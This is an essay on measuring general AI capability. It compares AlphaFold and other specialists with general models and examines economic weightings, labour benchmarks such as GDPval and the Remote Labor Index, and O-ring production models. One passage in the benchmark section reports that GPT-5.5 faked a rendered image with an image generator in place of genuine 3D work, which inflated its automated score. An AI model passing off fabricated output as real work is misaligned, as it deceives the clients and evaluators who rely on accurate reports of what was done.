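Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a company review of the first five years, cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. Laboratories that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not account for the whole difference. Still, no general assistant had a comparable record in biology when the prize was awarded.

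### Where AlphaFold goes wrong

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data. For amino acids scored above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, but 10% were more than 2 ångströms out of place. Two laboratory structures of the same protein, from different kinds of crystal, typically differed by 0.3 ångströms.

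The side chains, which stick out from the backbone, were less accurate too. About 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2% when one laboratory structure was used in place of another. The error rate was the same for amino acids that matter to the protein's function, which is a problem for anyone designing a drug to fit them. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and checking the details in a laboratory.

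AlphaFold is also poor at predicting how mutations change a protein's structure. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins, replacing amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. With 40% of the sequence replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. It did much the same for 15 proteins known to switch folds after particular mutations.

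Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold matches sequences to structures from its training data instead of applying the physics of folding. They compared each prediction with AlphaFold's earlier one, so the main experiment doesn't show what shape each mutated protein would take. The fold-switching proteins are better evidence, since researchers have observed those changes in the laboratory.

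*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a case that supports the same conclusion. AlphaFold 2 predicted one fold for the protein Sa1 V90T when given its usual large set of related sequences. When researchers supplied just one related sequence, from a protein with a different fold, it predicted that fold instead.

AlphaFold is uneven even within its specialty. It is superb at predicting the main shape of a natural protein, less good at fine detail, and unreliable about the effects of mutations. A list that counts protein structure as one domain would hide these differences.

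### General models catch up in mathematics

In 2024, the best AI system for mathematical proofs was a specialist. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and some problems took the systems up to three days. Neither system was open to the public.

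A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. They worked in ordinary language and within the pupils' time limit. Neither company had released its model at the time.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once. OpenAI produced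 both the September solution and the October results in-house.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof checkers that every step was valid. Claude is a general model, but Alpöge works for its developer and may have had access to a version that isn't public. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes "heavy AI usage" in that work too.

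The public therefore may not be able to use the systems with the highest peak performance, although a released model, GPT-6 Astra, has nearly mastered the FrontierMath benchmark. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is partly misleading because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that now lead in mathematics belong to the same families as the assistants that write letters and repair code.

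This counts against the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that a specialist should beat a system that divides its capacity among many tasks. They make an exception for general models that develop specialised parts, such as models that send each input to a subset of their parameters. With that exception, hardly any result could refute the argument, because any general model that wins may have developed such parts.

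The argument also assumes that both systems have the same resources. A company can spend far more on a model that suits millions of customers than on one that only proves theorems, so the general model may be better at mathematics even if it uses only a fraction of its own capacity for it.

### Where specialists still lead

Chess engines remain far ahead of people. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has held, while Stockfish, a leading engine, is rated above 3,600 on lists that compare engines with one another. The gap is approximate because the two ratings come from separate groups of players. If the ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score less than 2% of the points in a match against Stockfish.

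Language models started far lower. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament between general models in August 2025, and Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200. That estimate is more than a year old and later models may play much better, but they would need to gain some 2,400 points to catch up.

Specialists probably still lead in protein structure as well. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues studied how the proteins of viruses that infect people fit together in pairs. They ran AlphaFold 2 and a version of it for groups of proteins on 2,812 sets of viral proteins and found 8,028 pairs with high confidence scores. These pairs fell into 1,598 distinct types of contact, 471 of which resembled nothing that laboratories had seen. The database added the results in September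 2026, five years after AlphaFold 2's publication. The study shows that researchers at Google DeepMind, Nvidia and several universities chose a specialist tool for this job, though it didn't test that tool against a general model.

Chess and protein structure suit specialist systems because the task hardly changes, success has a clear measure, and most of the useful information is not text. Mathematics also has a clear measure of success, but mathematicians write their ideas in words and symbols, which language models learn from.

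### The case for ranking by the peak

Scientists often value the best result and ignore the failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one proof is 95%, and a checker such as Lean can reject the failed attempts with little computation. Mathematicians can therefore get a proof from a model whose average performance on the theorem is very poor.

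The best reply is that a result may be worth little without an explanation. Tao (2026) made this point about the Navier–Stokes problem five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that solving it would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the ideas they expect to find while working on it, and a solution written mostly by AI could ruin the problem as a source of those ideas.

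Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Finding a proof and explaining it are different abilities, and in this case AI was much better at the first. The gap needn't always be so large. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also used AI to write a human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

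Tao's objection is weaker for AlphaFold, because a biologist can use a correct protein structure without knowing how the program predicted it. Ranking by peak performance therefore makes most sense when the result is useful in itself and easy to check.

Narrow abilities can also matter strategically long before any system is good at everything. Williams points out that solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work used to improve AI models, so exceptional mathematical ability might speed up AI research. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Such ability can also appear with little warning. Forecasters with strong records had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

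But the best-domain rule is a poor way to watch for this, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous abilities from harmless ones. Stockfish exceeds people at chess by a wider margin than most systems do at anything, yet it gives governments no reason to worry. Anyone concerned about a particular ability should measure it directly, whatever the system's overall rank.

### Adaptability instead of a list

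Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system learns new skills instead of scoring it on a fixed list of abilities, since there is no end to the skills one could test. They call human generality an illusion, because people overlook the vast number of tasks they can't do. Their goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't.

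AlphaFold, their main example of successful specialisation, would do badly by this standard. Its designers built in features that suit three-dimensional structures. For instance, the network updates its information about pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle. Nobody could teach the finished program an unrelated task such as folding laundry. Google DeepMind's researchers, rather than their software, adapted when they moved from board games to proteins.

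The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues is also broader than its emphasis on specialisation suggests, because a system must be able to learn *any* human task. A system that could never learn to read a map would fail, however fast it learned everything else. But this all-domains threshold applies to learning rather than current performance. The system doesn't need to have mastered every task at once, so the standard is easier to meet than some definitions of AGI.

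An evaluator who measures learning speed still needs a rule for combining results across tasks. Suppose system A learns one task in 1 hour and another in 100, while system B takes 20 hours for each. B is faster by the arithmetic mean (20 hours versus 50.5), but A is faster by the geometric mean (10 hours versus 20). The evaluator also has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict them to useful ones but leave open how to define usefulness.

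Their idea is still a good answer to one weakness of fixed lists, which is that developers can train for the tests. A system that scores well on the abilities tested this year may be a worse purchase than its profile suggests if it can't learn the ones tested next year.

### The case for breadth

Breadth is most useful to someone who has to choose a system before knowing the task. For example, an office might face one of ten equally likely tasks and need a score of at least 40 on whichever comes up. The even generalist, with 40 in every domain, is certain to be good enough. The specialist, with 400 in one domain and 1 in the rest, has only a one-in-ten chance, and the 360 points it has above the requirement in its best domain don't improve those odds.

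A defender of specialists can reply that the office doesn't have to choose just one system. If it can rent any of ten specialists once it knows the task, it will score 400 every time. That works for a drug company that knows it wants protein structures, but less well for a person who asks an assistant twenty different things in a morning, some of which require a combination of abilities that no specialist has.

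The other argument for breadth is transfer: skill at familiar tasks carries over to new ones. Burnell and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this of general faculties. For example, a system that can't plan will probably struggle with any long task, and one with poor social understanding will struggle in complicated social situations. They acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

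*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that creativity partly transfers between general and scientific questions. The study asked language models open-ended questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each model produced before it began to repeat itself or stopped making sense. Models that scored well on general questions also tended to score well on 155 scientific ones, with a correlation of 0.76. But the models ranked differently on the two sets, and even the strongest produced many ideas for some questions and few for others. Another language model judged the answers, so the counts measure variety and coherence better than scientific value.

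Breadth has to be tested across many tasks, since even a spectacular success at one of them is weak evidence about the others. In November 2026, the month when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch found that none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any task it tested. Williams considers the possibility that such models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

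### One system or several

The choice between peak performance and breadth partly disappears if an assistant and the specialist it calls on count as one system. The table shows what each version could do with a protein already in AlphaFold's database, a protein not in it, and an ordinary tax question.

| What counts as the system | Protein in the database | Protein not in it | Tax question |
|---|---|---|---|
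| AlphaFold alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant alone | Unreliable | No | Yes |
| Assistant with database access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assistant that can run AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the assistant in the last row dominates AlphaFold. With the invented scores, an even generalist that could use the specialist would score 400 in one domain and 40 in the other nine. Its arithmetic mean would be 76, compared with about 40 for either system alone, and its minimum would still be 40.

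Connections of this kind already exist. In October 2026, the US branch of the Protein Data Bank (RCSB PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, released a tool that lets AI agents search its records instead of relying on memory. In *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026), RCSB PDB warns that a language model working from memory can give outdated or invented details about a structure.

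Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how it works inside and its parts may be impossible to separate. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too. But if the assistant can search the internet during a memory test, the test measures how well it searches. They also want the people in the comparison to have the same tools as the AI. A biologist with AlphaFold then gets the same structure as an assistant with AlphaFold, so using the tool ranks the assistant above AlphaFold itself but not above people who also have it.

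An assistant that uses AlphaFold inherits its faults as well as its strengths. If a user asks whether a mutation would make a protein collapse, the assistant might run AlphaFold 3, get back the original shape with a high confidence score, and wrongly reassure the user. To avoid this, the assistant has to recognise when the tool is unreliable. Evaluators should therefore test the assistant's own judgement by including questions that the tool answers badly as well as ones it answers well.

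Whether several general models count as one system can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Mathur and colleagues combined leading models so that they pooled their knowledge and built on one another's ideas, and the combinations beat each individual model on the scientific questions. A company that sold such a combination as one product would move up the ranking without training a new model. Combining models takes extra computing, though, so a fair comparison would also report how much computing each system used.

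A system can also include people. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore a joint achievement of a mathematician and a model. It is less clear how far Claude would have got with someone who knew no number theory.

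## Weighting abilities by economic value

Most of the averages so far gave every domain the same weight. Another option is to weight each ability by how much people pay for the work that uses it. OpenAI's 2018 charter relies on this idea in defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition was still on the company's website in June 2026.

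OpenAI has also used other wordings. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead, which is easier to satisfy because an automated system may still need close supervision. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work.

### What "most" could mean

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task. Of these, 45 are done at a computer, take up 40% of working hours and pay $50 an hour. The other 55 are physical and pay $20 an hour. A system that beats people at every computer task and no physical one outperforms them on 45% of tasks, 40% of hours and 62.5% of wages, so it counts as AGI only if "most" refers to wages. If physical work is excluded, the system counts as AGI on all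 three measures.

Counting whole jobs is a stricter test than counting tasks, because a system that can do nine tenths of the tasks in every job would easily pass a test based on tasks but couldn't do any job in full. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably, and AGI Society lists his "employment test" among the proposed tests for AGI.

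The charter also leaves open which humans a system must outperform. A system might beat the median accountant but not the one a large company would hire. The charter doesn't account for cost either, so a system that drafts a slightly better contract than a lawyer would count as outperforming her even if it cost a hundred times her fee.

Whatever the unit, the charter's rule is a weighted count threshold. A system passes if the domains where it beats people carry more than half of the total weight. The even generalist scores 40 in every domain, so it beats people in none of them and gets 0%. The specialist passes only if its one domain carries more than half of the weight. The uneven frontier model scores above the human level of 100 in six of ten domains, so with equal weights it gets 60% and passes.

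### A higher score with no new ability

Suppose the market gives each of the uneven model's eight strong domains 12% of the weight and each of its two weak ones 2%. Its capped average becomes 0.96 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 + 0.02 × 10, or 97.2, compared with 86 under equal weights, although the model's abilities haven't changed. If the market instead gives each weak domain 26% and each strong one 6%, the capped average is 63.6. The domains where the model beats people carry 72% of the weight in the first economy and 36% in the second, so the model passes the charter's test only in the first.

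Low weights on weak domains can also raise the model's score on the stricter averages. With weights of 12% and 2%, the capped harmonic mean rises from 50 to 83.3, while the minimum stays at 10. The model scores below 100 on every average only because its weak domains have some weight. If nobody paid for them, their weight would be zero and the model would score 100.

Such weights are hard to estimate because people rarely pay for an ability on its own. A lawyer's fee covers reading, reasoning and memory together, with no obvious way to divide it among them. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 avoid this problem by testing whole pieces of work.

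### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from economically valuable digital work in the United States. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it chose the digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, using task lists from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

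Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a report. Other experts in the same occupation compared this product with an AI model's version, without labels showing which was which. They chose the better one or called a tie, taking over an hour per comparison. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

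The first results covered 220 of the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

Wages determined which occupations were included, but they don't affect the score. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, and a task worth $12.59 counts as much as one worth $4,114. A task's value is the time it takes a person multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. Weighting tasks by value would probably have lowered the first scores, because the models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as the tasks got longer.

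A high win rate doesn't translate directly into savings either. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed when an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the expert's checking time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the expert, but its win rate was 39%, so the whole process, including checking and redoing failed work, was only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the process slower. Because checking takes 27% as long as doing the task, trying a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 27%.

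The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from finished freelance work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They left out categories that involve physical work, contact with the client, or results that a judge can't inspect in a web browser. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. On average, a project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633.

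An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if a majority think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's. Pairs of judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time.

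Mazeika and colleagues also added up what clients had paid for the projects that each agent completed, out of a possible $143,991.

| Agent | Projects completed | Value completed | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

All four score lower by value than by count because the projects they completed were cheaper than average. Weighting by value also moves GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, but their scores are based on only four and five projects, so one more well-paid project could reverse the order again.

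Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cited comparisons from Anthropic that put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

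Better models may not account for the whole increase. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave agents one hour and little useful software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts.

### Why the two tests give such different pictures

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The median task in GDPval's public set is worth about $175 and the median project in the index cost $200, so price doesn't explain the gap. Similarly priced work can differ greatly in how hard it is for a machine.

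The kind of work involved probably explains much of the difference. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and produce text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index contains far more visual and audio work, partly because judges have to see or hear the result. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models are generally weaker at this kind of work. The index also uses projects that clients commissioned, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test.

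The longer projects in the index may matter less than they seem to. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate didn't fall as projects took humans longer to complete. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Grading doesn't explain the lower scores on the Remote Labor Index either. When GPT-5 lost a comparison on GDPval, graders most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. A judge for the Remote Labor Index could pass such work if it met the brief.

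Whether GPT-5.2 beats people at "most" work therefore depends on how much paid work resembles each test. If all paid work resembled one test or the other, GPT-5.2 would match or beat people on more than half of it only if at least 69% resembled GDPval. Neither test covers physical work or work that requires talking to clients and colleagues, and both supply all the necessary information in advance. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

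Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't show that employers can do without people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that we can't judge whether AI meets an economic definition of AGI without evidence that it is replacing labour.

### Other tests of professional work in 2026

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, which is closer to office work than following GDPval's tidy instructions. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, though on a revised version of the test.

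In APEX-Agents, an AI model grades the answers against a list of facts, which is safer than having an AI model judge creative work. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

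*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported almost the opposite result in November. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Opus 5.5 was the best all-round model, so the same system looks strong in law and finance on one test and nearly useless on the other. The results differ mainly because the *GDPx* tasks are harder, as Kan and colleagues wanted to challenge the best models. Even if law gets a large economic weight, a model's score still depends on how difficult the test's designers make the legal tasks.

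Kan and colleagues also reject using GDP to choose domains. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models earn a high return, so their test leaves out fields such as government. Their selection depends on what AI could earn, whereas GDPval's depends on what people earn now. This approach suits an investor, but it leaves out too much paid work to test the charter's definition.

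Whether a model meets the "most" threshold can depend on the test. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of professional tasks, and at 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the use of office software.

The choice of weights would matter less for measuring progress if AI improved at everything together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. It found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. With improvement that broad, almost any set of weights would show progress, although the weights could still determine when a system reaches a given threshold. The study covers only tasks that a language model can attempt, so it doesn't show whether AI is improving at physical work at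 the same rate.

### What prices measure badly

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can make money without being intelligent, as the iPhone does. This is a good argument against a profit target, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. It is a weaker argument against the charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most of their work.

Wages are a better guide to work than sales are, but they reflect scarcity as well as difficulty. If half of a country's translators retired and the pay of the rest tripled, total pay for translation would rise by half, even though translating would be no harder. Difficulty also differs between people and machines. Cleaning hotel rooms pays little because many people can do it, but AI systems remain unreliable in cluttered rooms.

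Weights based on sales would leave out much of what makes a general assistant useful. They would exclude unpaid work, so childcare would count when a nursery provides it but not when a parent does. They would also exclude consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most people would have paid for something and what they did pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives people in the United States $172 billion of consumer surplus a year.

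Automation could also cost a system its AGI status, because it lowers the price of the work it takes over and therefore that work's weight in the average. Suppose AI cuts prices in the uneven model's eight strong domains by 90%, and people buy the same amount of everything. Those domains' share of spending falls from 96% to 71%, and the share of each weak domain rises from 2% to 15%. The model's capped average drops from 97.2 to 79.4, even though its abilities are unchanged.

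Mazeika and colleagues measure "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects in the Remote Labor Index would fall if clients used AI wherever it does an acceptable job for less. If AI could do one of three $100 projects for $5, the total would fall from $300 to $205, and autoflation would be 32%.

The freelance market already shows some of these effects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings predicted who got hired less accurately than before, while their hourly rates predicted it more accurately.

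But work doesn't always lose economic weight when it gets cheaper, because people may buy much more of it. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects, so the trend in prices depends on which contracts one counts.

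An evaluator can keep the weights steady by fixing prices at a date before automation. The Remote Labor Index does this by valuing each project at what the original client paid. The choice of date affects the verdict. With weights from 1800, when most people worked on farms, tractors and combine harvesters would outperform people at a large share of economically valuable work.

The best defence of economic weights is that they track consequences people care about. A government that expects job losses needs to know how much paid work a system can take over, which a test of musical pitch doesn't measure. Prices also come from millions of separate decisions to hire and buy, which makes them harder to manipulate than one researcher's list. This second advantage is smaller in practice, because people had to decide which work to leave out of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx.

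Hendrycks and colleagues accept that both kinds of measurement are useful, but they describe their own test as a measure of human-level rather than "economy-level" AI and leave economic measurement to others. The objections to using prices are strongest when the goal is to measure intelligence. Using prices to estimate effects on work mainly requires a fixed date and a broad sample of jobs, but a sum of task values can still mislead when a cheap task delays an expensive one.

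### What AlphaFold is worth

AlphaFold ranks very low if the weights come from wages. The people who determine protein structures earn a tiny fraction of all wages, and the invented specialist needs a far larger share of the weight to beat the even generalist, whether or not scores are capped. Weighting by sales doesn't raise AlphaFold's rank either, because its database is free. If a company uses a prediction to develop a successful medicine, the income counts as sales of the medicine.

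Valuing the database's 260 million predictions at the cost of the laboratory work instead gives far too high a figure, because nobody would have bought that many structures at that price and a prediction isn't as reliable as a measurement. If a laboratory structure cost $50,000, the predictions would be worth $13 trillion, more than four times the yearly wages of all 44 GDPval occupations. Predicting protein structures would then be most of the economically valuable work on the list, and AlphaFold could pass the charter's test for AGI.

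AlphaFold's scientific value is somewhere between zero and $13 trillion, and no market price can narrow that range. A research funder could reasonably rank AlphaFold above a general assistant for its record in biology, but would have to judge the value of the science directly.

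## Production models in which the weakest task limits output

Most products need all of their tasks done, which is lost when the values of separate tasks are simply added up. A restaurant with a superb chef but nobody to wash the dishes soon stops serving food. Economists often model this kind of production with a power mean, in which the exponent p can be measured because it describes how readily firms replace one input with another.

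### What the exponent measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is linked to p by

σ = 1 / (1 − p)

In a power mean, one more unit of an input raises output in proportion to the amount already in use raised to the power p − 1. A firm that minimises its costs chooses amounts that make these increases proportional to the inputs' prices. If input A's price doubles relative to B's, the firm multiplies the ratio of A to B by 2^(−σ), where σ = 1/(1 − p).

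| p | σ | A per unit of B after A's relative price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | Infinite | 0% of the earlier ratio |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 71% |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 81% |
| −∞ (the minimum) | 0 | 100% |

Fourati's range of exponents, from −1 to 1, therefore covers every σ from 0.5 upwards.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used price changes to estimate σ between computing power and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which makes p about 0.61. But when Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the newest models it could run, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically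 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither computing power nor staff could substitute for the other.

The first estimate would rank the uneven frontier model above the even generalist, and the second would reverse that order. Both use the same 27 yearly observations and assume that every laboratory's research computing was a third of its training computing. Both also estimate σ between computing and labour, which have prices. Nobody sells reasoning and memory separately, so σ between them can't be estimated this way.

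### The O-ring model

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because a launch in cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around such failures. Each step has a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off the value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

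y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of steps and B is the output per worker when everything goes perfectly.

With twenty steps at quality 0.95, the firm produces 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of its maximum output. If one step falls to 0.2, it produces 0.95¹⁹ × 0.2, or about 0.08. Perfecting the other nineteen steps would raise that only to 0.2. Quality can't exceed 1, so a superhuman ability can do little to make up for a weak one.

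For a fixed number of steps, the O-ring model ranks systems by the product of their qualities, which gives the same order as the equally weighted geometric mean (p = 0), not the weakest-domain rule. A system with one step at 0.3 ranks above a system with two steps at 0.5 if all other steps are perfect, although its minimum is lower. But a single bad step lowers the geometric mean far less than it lowers the product. When one of the twenty steps falls from 0.95 to 0.2, the mean drops only from 0.95 to 0.88, while output drops by 79%. A tester who reports the geometric mean would therefore rank systems as the model does but make a severe fault look minor.

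Kremer assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that a firm can't replace quality with quantity. For example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. The second assumption often fails for AI, because a model can attempt a step many times and keep a result that a program has verified, such as a proof checked by Lean. Without a reliable check, extra attempts only produce more answers to choose from.

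The model also predicts that skilled people will work together, because a mistake reduces output more when everyone else does well. Dropping one step from 0.95 to 0.2 lowers output by 28% of the maximum if the other nineteen are at 0.95, but by only 1% if they are at 0.8. Kremer notes that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, though he accepts that such facts have other explanations. For AI, the model implies that improving an AI system's weakest ability raises output most in work that is otherwise nearly flawless.

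### Weak links and growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that every task is essential and set σ between tasks at 0.3, which makes p about −2.33. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work.

Their evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Most studies of substitution between capital and labour estimate σ at between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks must be lower because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. They add that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% although computing power had grown enormously, as expected when σ is below 1.

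Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. With σ below 1, p is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Thinking work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
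| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth, but if σ is 1, unlimited productivity in any task would make output infinite.

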